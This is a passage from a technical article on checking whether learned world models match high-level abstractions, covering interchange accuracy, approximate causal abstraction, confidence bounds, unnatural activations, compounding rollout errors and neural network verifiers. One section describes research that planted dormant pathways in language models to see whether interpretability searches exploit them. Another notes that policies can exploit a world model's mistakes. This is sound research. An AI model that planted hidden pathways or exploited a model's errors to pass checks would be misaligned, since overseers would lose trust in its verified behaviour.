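where each of the three records whether a certain pair of symbols matches or differs. Using DAS, they looked for the final answer at an early position in the network and got an IIA of about 0.78. They then linked two inputs if swaps between them worked in both directions, and searched for groups of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked.

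"o₁ and o₂" was mostly false in one group of inputs and mostly true in the other. When it is false, the answer is just o₃, so in the first group a subspace that holds only o₃ looks as if it holds the answer. Swaps worked within each group but usually failed between them. When Li and colleagues added "o₁ and o₂" to the high-level model as a separate variable, DAS found a place in the network where that variable scored almost perfectly.

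A verifier could use the same method to discover that the vehicle model needs a variable for speed. The method could propose better cells, but it couldn't prove anything about them, because the groups allow 2% of pairs to fail and exclude every input that the network gets wrong.

### A sound model can score no better than chance

Soundness lets the high-level model err in one direction, by allowing steps that the network never takes. IIA counts any disagreement as a failure.

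In the earlier example of the vehicle with speeds up to 2, Far contains 18 states. Fifteen of them stay in Far at the next step, and three move to Near: (4, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 2). A sound model therefore needs an edge from Far to itself and another from Far to Near. To compute an agreement score, however, we need a single prediction for each state. If we pick one of the two allowed cells at random, the sound model agrees with the vehicle half the time. If we also give Far an unnecessary edge to Hit, the model is still sound, but its score drops to 33%.

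A rival model that always predicts Far matches the vehicle in 15 of the 18 states, or 83%. If a verifier makes this prediction the only edge out of Far, the checker reports that the vehicle never gets near the obstacle. It reports the same result when the speed limit is 3, even though the fastest vehicles then collide.

A fairer score would count a success whenever the vehicle's next cell is among those the model allows, which is how we got the 99.9% above. Every sound model would then score 100%, including one with every possible edge, which can't be used to prove that anything is safe. The score is therefore useful only together with a measure of how many edges the model has, and even 100% on a sample doesn't show that no edge is missing.

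### The right output with the wrong next state

IIA compares only outputs, so you can compute it without writing down the state map τ. The disadvantage, as Erik and his co-authors point out in a comparison of interpretability tests on the Alignment Forum, is that an IIA of 100% doesn't guarantee a valid causal abstraction if the high-level model has several intermediate variables. (It does if there is only one, under the conditions given earlier.) In the extreme case where both models always give the same constant output, the high-level model can contain any mechanism and still pass.

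The problem can arise with a world model without anything so artificial. Suppose the network outputs a picture that shows the vehicle's next distance but not its speed. The true rule for coasting is that d falls by s and s stays the same. Suppose also that the high-level model has one mistake: it lowers s by 1 after each coasting step. Whatever distance or speed we swap in, this model predicts the same next distance as the true rule, so the IIA for the next picture is 100%.

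But the model checker also uses the next speed. From d = 5 and s = 3, the high-level model coasts to d = 2 with s = 2, brakes to d = 1 with s = 1, and then stops. The real vehicle reaches d = 2 with its speed still 3, so at the next step it brakes to 2 and collides. A test that compared pictures two steps later would have caught this mistake, but a hidden quantity can take much longer to affect the network's pictures.

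The post also describes locally consistent abstractions, a test that is closer to what a checker needs. The test uses an explicit τ and compares only the immediate effects of a step, including the intermediate values. Applied to a single step of a world model, this is the closure condition. If it held exactly for all possible values, the full causal abstraction condition would follow.

The disadvantage is that we have to learn τ. In the worst case this is as hard as breaking a code, because the activations may hold the variable in a scrambled form that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. If we check the condition only on sampled activations, the result is again an average.

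### Worst-case and average error

Researchers who study causal abstraction have long accepted that most high-level models are only approximately right. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern measure how wrong they are. They start with a distance between high-level states, written dist here, which the modeller chooses. The error of a high-level model H of a network L is then

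max dist( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

where the maximum is over every context u and every allowed intervention i, and τ_U is the translation of contexts that makes the result smallest. If the error is at most α, H is a τ-α approximate abstraction. When α is 0, this is the exact definition again.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern also give a version for contexts with known probabilities. It averages over contexts instead of taking the maximum, but still takes the worst intervention. A further version adds an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention. For example, setting a room to 70°F could mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan makes this very unlikely. This version averages over contexts and over the ways of carrying out an intervention, then takes the worst high-level intervention.

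IIA corresponds to a fourth kind of error that averages over everything, including the high-level interventions, so it doesn't estimate any of the other three. The distance in this error is 0 if the outputs agree and 1 if they don't.

Suppose there are ten high-level interventions, two equally likely ways to carry out each one, and 1,000 equally likely contexts. Exactly one of the 20,000 combinations fails.

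| How the errors are combined | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst case over interventions and contexts | 100% |
| Worst low-level intervention, averaged over contexts | 0.1% |
| Worst high-level intervention, averaged over contexts and ways to carry it out | 0.05% |
| Average over everything, as in IIA | 0.005% |

The IIA in this example is 99.995%. Averaging makes sense for a thermostat, because nobody cares about a way of heating a room that never happens, but a safety proof has to cover combinations that can happen, even if they are rare.

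A nonzero bound on the worst-case error doesn't make H sound, but a verifier can use it to compensate for the error. If the predicted distance to the obstacle is never off by more than α, the verifier can add an edge to every cell within α of the prediction, and no edge will be missing. An average error gives no such margin, because any single prediction could be off by far more than the average.

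Small numerical errors can also put a state in the wrong cell. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) proves a bound that links the average distortion of a network's output scores to IIA, but the bound depends on the gap between the top two scores. If two answers are almost tied, a tiny distortion can change which one wins. The same problem occurs at the boundary of a bad cell, since distances of 0.01 and 0 are almost equal but only 0 is a collision.

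Averages also depend on how often each situation comes up. If a new timetable made every vehicle start at speed 3, the rule "Near stays Near" would go from fitting 98% of runs to fitting none. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, try to protect against such changes. They consider every distribution of outside factors within a chosen distance of the one estimated from data, and learn the state map with the smallest error under the worst of them.

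For the vehicle, such a range might let the share of speed-3 runs rise from 2% to 5%. Taking the worst case over these distributions is stricter than using a single distribution, but it doesn't give the worst case over individual states. For practical reasons, Felekis and colleagues also average over interventions. A small enough group of dangerous states could therefore still have little effect on the result.

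### What a confidence bound certifies

Researchers usually report IIA as a single number from a few thousand tests. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) adds confidence bounds. The analyst must first declare distributions of inputs and interventions. The true IIA is the average over those distributions, and the tests are a sample from them.

If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured average is within

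√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true one. For 5,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is about 0.019 in either direction. But people often watch the score as the tests run and stop when it looks good, which makes the bound invalid. Asiaee therefore divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, giving the nth a share of 6δ/(π²n²). The bound now holds at every n at once, but at 5,000 tests it has widened to 0.046.

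A tighter method uses imaginary bets. For each possible value m of the true average, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m on every test. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so we can reject any m for which the gambler reaches 20. When nearly all the tests have the same result, the betting method needs 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the Hoeffding method.

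Asiaee tried both methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The high-level models were smaller networks that replaced the 512 neurons of the second hidden layer with 64, 128 or 256. Each test took two images, swapped each retained value between them with probability p, made the corresponding swap in the original network, and compared the predicted digits. Here are the scores for the models with 256 neurons:

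| How the smaller network was made | IIA, p = 0.1 | IIA, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the neurons that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merging neurons with learned linear formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Removing neurons at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With p = 0.1, the betting method needed 64 tests to certify that the first model's IIA was at least 0.90, compared with 1,141 for the Hoeffding method. With p = 0.5, it could not certify 0.90 for any of the reduced models.

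The fidelity score fell from 0.990 to 0.689 when the tests swapped about half the coordinates instead of a tenth, although the network and its high-level model stayed the same. Both scores are correct for their own distribution of swaps, and a verifier has no obvious reason to prefer either, because using a world model doesn't involve swapping neurons.

The bounds certify only the average under the declared distributions. Asiaee states that they don't show whether the metric is right or whether the high-level model captures the network's causal structure. In the vehicle example, a certificate that the rule fits at least 97% of runs would be correct even though every speed-3 run ends in a collision.

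The method can test suspicious cases more often to try to find failures faster, and it corrects for this by giving the oversampled cases less weight. One experiment tried to show that a poor high-level model had an IIA below 0.70. Random sampling needed a median of 88 tests over five runs, while a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed 118. The model failed almost half the time, so directed sampling had little room to help, but it may do better when failures are rare.

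If every test succeeds, the calculation is simpler. Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n independent tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
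|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

After a million successful tests, the bound still allows about three failures in the next million steps, which take 28 hours for a world model that makes ten predictions a second. This assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the states the world model encounters in use. The absence of an edge requires a bound of zero, which no number of tests can give.

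### The states we test and the states the vehicle reaches

Swapping activations can create states that never occur. For example, if we take the distance from a vehicle that has slowed down at d = 1 and put it into a run at speed 2, we get (1, 2). This is the only state in Near from which a vehicle with a speed limit of 2 would collide, and as we saw at the start, the vehicle never reaches it.

This vehicle has 26 reachable states, which make 676 ordered pairs of a base and a source. If we swap the distance in every pair, 16 of the swaps produce the unreachable state (1, 2), and the other 660 produce reachable states. The rule "Near stays Near" fails in those 16 cases, so it scores 97.6%. But the rule is true of every state this vehicle can reach, and the safety proof based on it is valid. The same rule scored slightly higher when some vehicles started at speed 3, fitting 98% of runs, but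 there the proof was invalid.

The opposite problem is that tests may miss states that do occur. If 2% of runs start at speed 3, a random sample of 100 runs has a 13% chance of containing none of them. If one run in a million starts at speed 3, we need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that unnatural states are almost unavoidable. For example, if the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin, an intervention can take the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r). The resulting state, (r, r), lies outside the disc because its distance from the origin is r√2.

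Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually leave the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The vehicle's reachable states illustrate this. On a grid of distance against speed, they fill a rectangle except for the corner (1, 2). Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, all produced activations in language models that differed measurably from the natural ones.

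*Causal Abstraction* and related work define agreement for interventions in general, but tests on a network can use only values that the network produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls the resulting relation an interchange abstraction, which is a constructive abstraction whose condition needs to hold only for these values and their combinations. Even perfect agreement on every possible swap would therefore leave untested any value that no source run produced. For a world model, this could include hidden states that appear only late in a long run.

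### When an unnatural state gives the expected answer

An unnatural state is often harmless. If the change lies entirely in directions that don't affect later layers, the rest of the computation is unchanged. But it may also activate a normally inactive part of the network, like the dormant neuron in the example by Makelov and colleagues. Grant and colleagues show that this can happen even without a search for a direction. They add the average difference between classes A and B to an activation from class B. Their small network then outputs A, as expected, but in one of the two cases it does so only through a hidden unit that no natural input activates.

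The same change can also have effects that a test doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. When that number is below 0.75, the altered state gives A. Between 0.75 and 1, it gives C, whereas a natural state gives C only above 1. Testing only values below 0.75 would miss this problem.

IIA is a poor guide to how far a method moves activations from their natural values. In a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues compared an alignment map trained on the network's answers with one trained to keep swapped states close to natural ones. Divergence was 0.032 with the first map and 0.007 with the second, but IIA was almost the same, at 0.997 and 0.9988.

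In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen (2026) tested whether real searches exploit silent pathways by planting some in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved exactly as before. Liu and Chen then trained DAS on the altered models to control whether a sentence continued with "he" or "she". For three of the four types of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps depended mainly on the planted pathways, which the models never used on their own.

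Checking whether the swapped activations looked natural did not expose these cases. On the pronoun task, swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Forcing the later neurons back into their normal ranges and checking whether the answer stayed the same worked better. This caught 80% to 94% of the false successes when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

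In the unmodified models, ordinary swaps almost never failed this check, with a highest rate of 0.8% of successes. This is reassuring about the common methods, at least for the problems this check can detect. But when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task looked suspicious. They call these successes candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

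### A guarantee for every intervention, under one assumption

One can make a claim about every intervention after trying only a few, if one assumes more. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the observed data. The method looks for an intervention on which two candidates disagree, tries it on the real system, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until the remaining candidates agree on every intervention that changes less than a chosen amount from what was observed.

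If the true system was among the candidates, every survivor predicts it correctly under all interventions within the cost limit, including those nobody tried. This guarantee involves no averaging and no confidence level. Observation alone can't provide it, because some situations may never occur without an intervention. In one experiment, networks learned to read three coloured digits from images in which the colour always went with the size of the number. They made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when Khanzadeh and colleagues edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with the label based on its shape 26% of the time.

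The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify how a network read it, and every certificate was correct when the candidates included the network's true high-level model. A verifier of a world model would most want to check this assumption. Khanzadeh and colleagues also tested networks that bypassed a unit on which every candidate relied. The method could then issue wrong certificates with no sign of a problem. Twenty random interventions refuted 69% of the certificates that covered this unit. The others passed, but by the 3/n rule, twenty successful tests rule out only failure rates above about 15%.

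## How do small errors grow over a long run?

Interchange tests usually score one pass through a network, and closure tests score one step, so neither measures how often the high-level model and the network will disagree by the end of a long run.

The same question comes up within a single network, with layers in place of time steps. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) approach it with tools from abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by replacing exact values with coarse descriptions such as "positive". They divide the network and the high-level program into components that match one to one. For each component i, an abstraction function αᵢ translates the network's activations into high-level values, as the state map τ does, and a concretisation function γᵢ translates high-level values back into activations.

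Let xᵢ be the network's activations after component i, with x₀ as the input. Let gᵢ be the matching component of the high-level program, and let zᵢ be the value this program reaches when it starts from z₀ = α₀(x₀) and runs on its own. Palumbo and colleagues require four things, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε over a chosen distribution of inputs:

- **Prefix equivalence:** after every component, the high-level program has the value that αᵢ reads from the network.
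- **Component equivalence:** each high-level component gives the right next value if it starts from the value read from the network.
- **Prefix replaceability:** the network's output stays the same if the high-level program does the first i components' work, γᵢ translates the result into activations, and the network finishes the run.
- **Component replaceability:** the output stays the same if the high-level program replaces only component i.

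In symbols, prefix equivalence and component equivalence are

Pr[ αᵢ(xᵢ) = zᵢ ] ≥ 1 − ε

Pr[ αᵢ(xᵢ) = gᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁)) ] ≥ 1 − ε

Component equivalence corrects the high-level program before every step by giving it a fresh value from the network. Under prefix equivalence, the program continues from its own earlier results, including any mistakes, as a model checker does.

### Why good components can make a bad whole

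Palumbo and colleagues show how the two conditions are related. Suppose every component passes the component test with error rate ε. The high-level program is right after component i if it was right after component i − 1 and component i makes no error. Each component therefore adds at most ε to the probability of a mismatch, so this probability is at most iε after i components. If the errors are independent, the probability of agreement is at least (1 − ε)ⁱ, which is a slightly better bound. With ε = 0.01, the general bound allows a mismatch in up to 10% of cases after ten components and in every case after 100.

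Palumbo and colleagues prove even this weak bound for replaceability only under the further assumptions that γᵢ exactly reverses αᵢ and that every component of the network is invertible.

### Error rates inside two small transformers

Their main case study is a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. The input is a list of ten clauses over five true-or-false variables, such as "x₀ or not x₃", and the transformer decides whether any assignment of values makes every clause true. It gets 99.76% of new problems right. The proposed high-level program has three components:

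1. Parse the input into ten clauses.
2. Test the clauses against various assignments. Each of 34 neurons switches on for certain combinations of results.
3. Answer "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is on.

Each error rate in the table is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The 0.004% in the first column comes from finding no mismatches in 80,000 test problems.

| | Clauses | Neurons | Answer |
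|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The high-level program gets the pattern of active neurons wrong in up to 18.2% of problems but the answer wrong in only 1.3%. The last component outputs "satisfiable" if at least one neuron is active, so exactly which ones are active usually doesn't matter.

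Palumbo and colleagues also tried simpler rules for the neurons. These rules got the pattern wrong more often, in 30.9% of problems, but got the answer wrong less often, in 0.3%. Judged only by their answers, the simpler rules would therefore seem better, even though they describe the inside of the network less accurately. This matters for model checking if the neurons are the states that the checker searches.

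To see what happens without the prefix tests, Palumbo and colleagues damaged the parser in the high-level program so that it replaced each clause with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses, this changes at least one clause in about 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of problems. The component tests detected the damage in the parser, but their error rates for the neurons and the answer stayed at 18.2% and 0.4%, because these tests give the later components correct inputs. In the prefix tests, the error rate rose from 18.2% to 21.2% for the neurons and from 1.3% to 3.2% for the answer.

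Component tests alone could mislead an analyst here. The last component's error rate, 0.4%, underestimates how often the answer is wrong, while the sum of the three components' error rates, 28%, greatly overestimates it.

The second case study is a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues had proposed that the transformer turns the numbers into angles, adds the angles with trigonometric identities and looks for the best-fitting answer. They had tested the components separately but had not tested prefixes. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches in any of the four tests, which gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the mismatch rate.

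The result depends on what counts as a mismatch. The angles are continuous, so Palumbo and colleagues treated two intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the program and the network disagreed on every input. Similarly, the 2-SAT parser's error rate rises from 0.004% to 84.9% if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as different clauses. An error rate therefore applies only to a particular choice of high-level states, and a verifier has to use the same states in the model checker.

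### What interchange tests leave out

Palumbo and colleagues criticise IIA for not directly comparing the internal values of the network and the high-level model. They discuss an example by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues in which a network stores 1/x where the high-level model has x, but both produce the same outputs. Swapping the stored value between two runs has the same effect in both models, so IIA is perfect. Prefix equivalence can detect the difference if α must be linear, because no linear function turns 1/x into x for more than two values of x. If α can be any function, it can compute the reciprocal, so prefix equivalence is also perfect.

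A model checker could use either x or 1/x, since each determines the other. The criticism matters more when the internal values carry different information, as when the high-level model in the earlier example predicted the vehicle's next distance correctly but its next speed wrongly. In that example, prefix equivalence would fail after one step, before the wrong speed had affected any picture.

Like IIA, however, all four tests use samples, so they can't show that no state was missed.

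### From layers to time steps

A world model with a recurrent part applies the same network F at every step, so every function αᵢ becomes the state map τ and every component gᵢ becomes the high-level rule G. Component equivalence is then closure, tested on a sample, and prefix equivalence means that the high-level model, running on its own, keeps matching the network.

The bound carries over too. Suppose that, on the hidden states the network actually visits, G gives the wrong next cell with probability ε at each step. Then

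Pr[ the two runs disagree at some point in H steps ] ≤ Hε

If the model checker proves that the high-level model can't reach a bad cell in H steps, the network reaches a bad state with probability at most Hε. This assumes that bad cells contain all the bad states, and that the starting states and actions come from the same distribution as in the tests.

An error rate of 4% would look good in an interchange test. Over a run, it quickly becomes useless:

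| Steps | Bound Hε, with ε = 0.04 | If errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 12 | 48% | 39% |
| 25 | 100% | 64% |
| 100 | 100% | 98% |

For a world model that makes ten predictions a second, the general bound says nothing after two and a half seconds.

We can't assume independence to get the better figures. In the earlier example where 2% of vehicles started at a speed of 3, each of those runs broke the high-level rule exactly once in 20 steps. The error rate per step was therefore 0.1%, and the bound of 20 × 0.1% = 2% equals the share of runs that collided.

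To keep the probability of disagreement below 0.001 over 1,000 steps, ε must be at most one in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million independent tests without a failure. Meeting the same target over an hour of predictions, or 36,000 steps, takes about 108 million such tests.

Testing whole runs instead doesn't reduce the number of steps. To show that at most one run in 1,000 contains a disagreement, we need about 3,000 runs without one, which at 1,000 steps each is again three million steps. The advantage is that only the runs have to be independent, not the steps within them.

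### A condition that covers every policy

These numbers apply to a single policy, or way of choosing actions. A model checker for a Markov decision process usually computes the highest probability of reaching a bad state under any policy. For its answer to apply to the network, the error must be small for every hidden state and every action, however rarely they appear in the tests.

The usual measure of error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose that, for every hidden state and action, the network's distribution over next cells is within δ of the high-level model's. Then, for any policy, the network's probability of reaching a bad state within H steps differs from the high-level model's by at most Hδ.

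To prove this, run the two models side by side with the same actions. If two distributions are within δ of each other, we can draw one outcome from each in such a way that the outcomes are the same with probability at least 1 − δ. So as long as the two runs are in the same cell, they separate at the next step with probability at most δ. Over H steps, they separate with probability at most

1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ ≤ Hδ

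If the two runs never separate, either both reach a bad cell or neither does. Their probabilities of reaching a bad cell therefore differ by at most the probability that they separate.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses nearly the same argument to improve a classic result about how model errors affect a policy's predicted reward. It also uses an example, which we can adapt to the vehicle, to show that its bound can't be improved in general. A parked vehicle stays parked forever in one model, while in the other it rolls into the obstacle with probability δ at each step. With δ = 0.001, the chance of a collision within 1,000 steps is zero in the first model and 63% in the second.

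Without a time limit, the second vehicle is certain to collide eventually, however small δ is. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example for states whose transition probabilities match up to a small tolerance ε. It also gives a bound that holds if the matching never pairs a state that can still reach a bad state with one that can't. The probabilities of reaching a bad state then differ by at most ε times the expected number of steps until the run either reaches a bad state or can no longer reach one. If that takes 20 steps on average and ε = 0.001, the difference is at most 0.02, however long the run continues afterwards. But using this bound for a neural network requires finding out which hidden states can never lead to a bad one, which is the same safety problem the model checking is meant to solve.

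The condition on δ is also much stricter for a deterministic network, which gives one next cell a probability of 1. If two hidden states in the same cell go to different cells under the same action, any single distribution is at least 0.5 away from one of their next-cell distributions. So δ must be at least 0.5 unless the cells are exactly closed. The bound is useful mainly for world models with random transitions, such as DreamerV3.

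### How much data the stronger condition needs

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use this kind of bound for shielding, which checks an agent's actions as it learns and replaces those that are too risky. One version estimates the transition probabilities from experience and runs a model checker on the estimated model. They prove that if the estimates are within ε′/H in total variation for every state and action (equivalently, Hδ ≤ ε′), the model checker allows an action only when its true risk over H steps is acceptable. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a similar condition for estimating risk by simulation.

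Goodall and Belardinelli also calculate how much experience this takes. With |S| states, the agent must try every action in every state on the order of

(H/ε′)² × |S|

times, leaving out a logarithmic factor. For H = 1,000 and ε′ = 0.001, this is 10¹² times the number of states. Even the toy vehicle, with its 30 states, would need about 3 × 10¹³ trials of each action in each state. The three million tests above only had to rule out frequent disagreements under one policy, whereas here we have to measure every transition probability to within one in a million.

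In experiments with small sets of states, shielding usually kept the risk within the chosen limit. DreamerV3 with shielding also had few safety violations in the Atari game Seaquest. There, the guarantee depends on DreamerV3's predictions being accurate enough, which has to be assumed because nobody can try every action in every hidden state.

### How another policy can find the errors

A low average error can't replace a bound for every state and action. Suppose the vehicle can now accelerate while it is far from the obstacle. In the network, accelerating from speed 2 raises the speed to 3, but the high-level model mistakenly leaves it at 2. The policy used for testing accelerates from speed 2 in one step out of 10,000, so ε = 0.0001, and the network and the high-level model disagree in at most 0.2% of 20-step runs.

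Under a policy that accelerates at the first opportunity, a vehicle that starts at a distance of 9 and a speed of 2 reaches a speed of 3 and collides every time. The model checker still reports that every policy is safe, because no vehicle in the high-level model goes faster than 2.

If the new policy visits the states and actions where the model is wrong at most C times as often as the old one, the bound becomes CHε. The new policy takes the mispredicted action once every 20 steps, which is 500 times as often as before, so the bound is 500 × 20 × 0.0001 = 1. This means that up to 100% of runs could disagree, and in this example all of them do.

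This problem can also arise in ordinary training, because an agent that trains inside a world model looks for whatever earns a high predicted reward, including the model's mistakes. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to exploit repeatedly.

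Theoretical guarantees for learned models depend on which states and actions are used to train the model or measure its error. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a bound that averages the error over the states and actions that one policy produces, so the average must be recomputed for another policy. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee a nearly optimal policy only if some model has a low training error and the data come from a distribution that explores well.

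Dann and colleagues search for the model's mistakes by training a policy whose reward is the model's error at each step. They then collect more data where this policy goes and retrain the model. In continuous control tasks, this reduced the prediction error in the most exploitable regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. A verifier could use the same method to search for disagreements between the high-level model and the network. The search would be easier here because the verifier can run the network from any hidden state. Any disagreement it found would reveal a missing edge, but finding none would not prove that the high-level model and the network always agree.

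### When errors shrink

The bounds so far assume that the two models never agree again once they disagree. But later steps can remove an error, as the last component of the 2-SAT program often did. Whether they do depends on the system's dynamics, which we can describe more precisely when predictions are numbers instead of cells.

Let eₖ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after k steps, and suppose that each step adds an error of at most ε. Let L be the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Then

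eₖ₊₁ ≤ L eₖ + ε

and, if the two runs start in the same state,

eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a multi-step bound of this kind for probabilistic models, and *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the version above. As *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) explains, the error stays limited if L is below 1, grows at most linearly if L is 1, and can grow geometrically if L is above 1. With ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

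| | After 12 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| L = 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| L = 1.1 | 0.21 | 1,378 |

Dynamics with L below 1 are called contracting. With L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, even in an endless run. If the predicted distance to an obstacle stays above 0.1, the true distance never reaches zero. This guarantee requires ε to be a worst-case error, not an average.

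Designers can also limit how fast prediction errors grow. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) adds layer normalisation, which keeps the network's activations at a fixed scale. This limits how far the predicted state can move in each step, so the state can't grow geometrically, though the prediction can still be wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists other remedies, such as shorter rollouts and regular corrections from new observations. These help an agent that can keep observing its surroundings, but a model checker has to predict the whole run in advance.

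Errors also have to contract in the quantity that determines safety. When the toy vehicle brakes to a stop, any error in its predicted speed disappears because the speed is zero in both models, but the error in its predicted distance remains. If the predicted speed is too low by 0.01 while the vehicle coasts, the predicted distance becomes 0.01 too large at the first step, 0.02 at the second, and 1 after 100 steps.

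## Can the match between network and high-level model be proved?

The guarantees for long runs require a limit on the worst error in any single step. Testing a sample of inputs can't establish this limit, but a neural network verifier sometimes can. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. It either proves that no input in the set gives a forbidden output, finds one that does, or stops without an answer. Researchers mostly use verifiers to show that tiny changes to an image can't change a classifier's answer, but we can also express the soundness condition for a state map as a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs.

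### One query for each cell and action

Let B be a region that contains every reachable hidden state. For each cell z and permitted action a, the verifier looks for a hidden state h with

h ∈ B, τ(h) = z and τ(F(h, a)) ∉ Post(z, a)

Post(z, a) is the set of cells that the high-level model can enter from cell z after action a. If the verifier proves that no such h exists, no edge is missing for that cell and action. If it finds one, we add the missing edge and run the query again. If it runs out of time, we can add every edge it failed to rule out, which makes the high-level model less precise but keeps it sound.

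A state map from DAS fits this format well. DAS gives r directions, the columns of Qᵣ, and the analyst adds thresholds along them. A cell is the set of hidden states h whose coordinates Qᵣᵀh lie between certain thresholds, and verifiers accept such linear inequalities. To find the next cell, we multiply the output of F by Qᵣᵀ, which adds one linear layer to the network. If the alignment map were an invertible neural network instead, the verifier would have to analyse its inverse before F and the map itself after F.

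For a world model with random transitions, the random draw can be another input. The verifier must then cover every value the draw can take, however unlikely.

### What a linear map leaves free

A few directions don't confine a hidden state very much. Suppose the hidden state has 192 numbers, as in the Fudan experiments, and DAS finds four directions for four variables. Each cell then limits four coordinates and leaves the other 188 free, so it stretches to infinity in 188 dimensions. Suppose also that the network predicts the vehicle's next distance almost correctly, as

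d′ = d − s + 0.01(w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₈₈)

where the w's are the coordinates that τ ignores. If the w's can be anything, so can d′, and every cell gets an edge to Hit. If we can prove that each w lies between −1 and 1, the error is at most 1.88. That is far better, but it still produces a false alarm whenever the true next distance is 1. In actual runs, the w's might mostly cancel. If each were 1 or −1 with a random sign, the error would typically be about 0.14. The verifier can't assume this and has to allow for 1.88, unless B rules out the worst combinations.

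So the region B needs its own proof, which must show that B contains every initial hidden state and that F maps every hidden state in B back into B under every permitted action. By induction, the network then never leaves B, so the queries for the cells cover every reachable hidden state.

Some architectures have such a region by design. In a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, each number in the new hidden state is a weighted average of its old value and a number between −1 and 1, so a hidden state that starts within these limits stays within them. But this region is large, because a DAS direction can mix all 192 numbers, and a coordinate along it can then reach √192, or about 13.9. One can instead draw a tighter region around sampled hidden states, with some margin, and use the verifier to check whether F maps the region into itself. If it doesn't, the region has to be enlarged, which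 makes all the other queries harder.

### How the cost grows

The number of queries is the number of cells times the number of actions. Four variables with ten values each give 10⁴ cells, and with five actions this makes 50,000 queries. At one minute per query, they take 35 days on one machine. Eight variables give 500 million queries, which take about 950 years. The queries are independent, so they can run in parallel, but each extra variable still multiplies the work by ten.

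The proof can use fewer queries, each covering a larger set of inputs. For the toy vehicle, it was enough to prove that a positive stopping margin stays positive, which takes one query per action. However, a verifier usually computes looser bounds on larger sets, and it may have to split them into many pieces to complete the proof.

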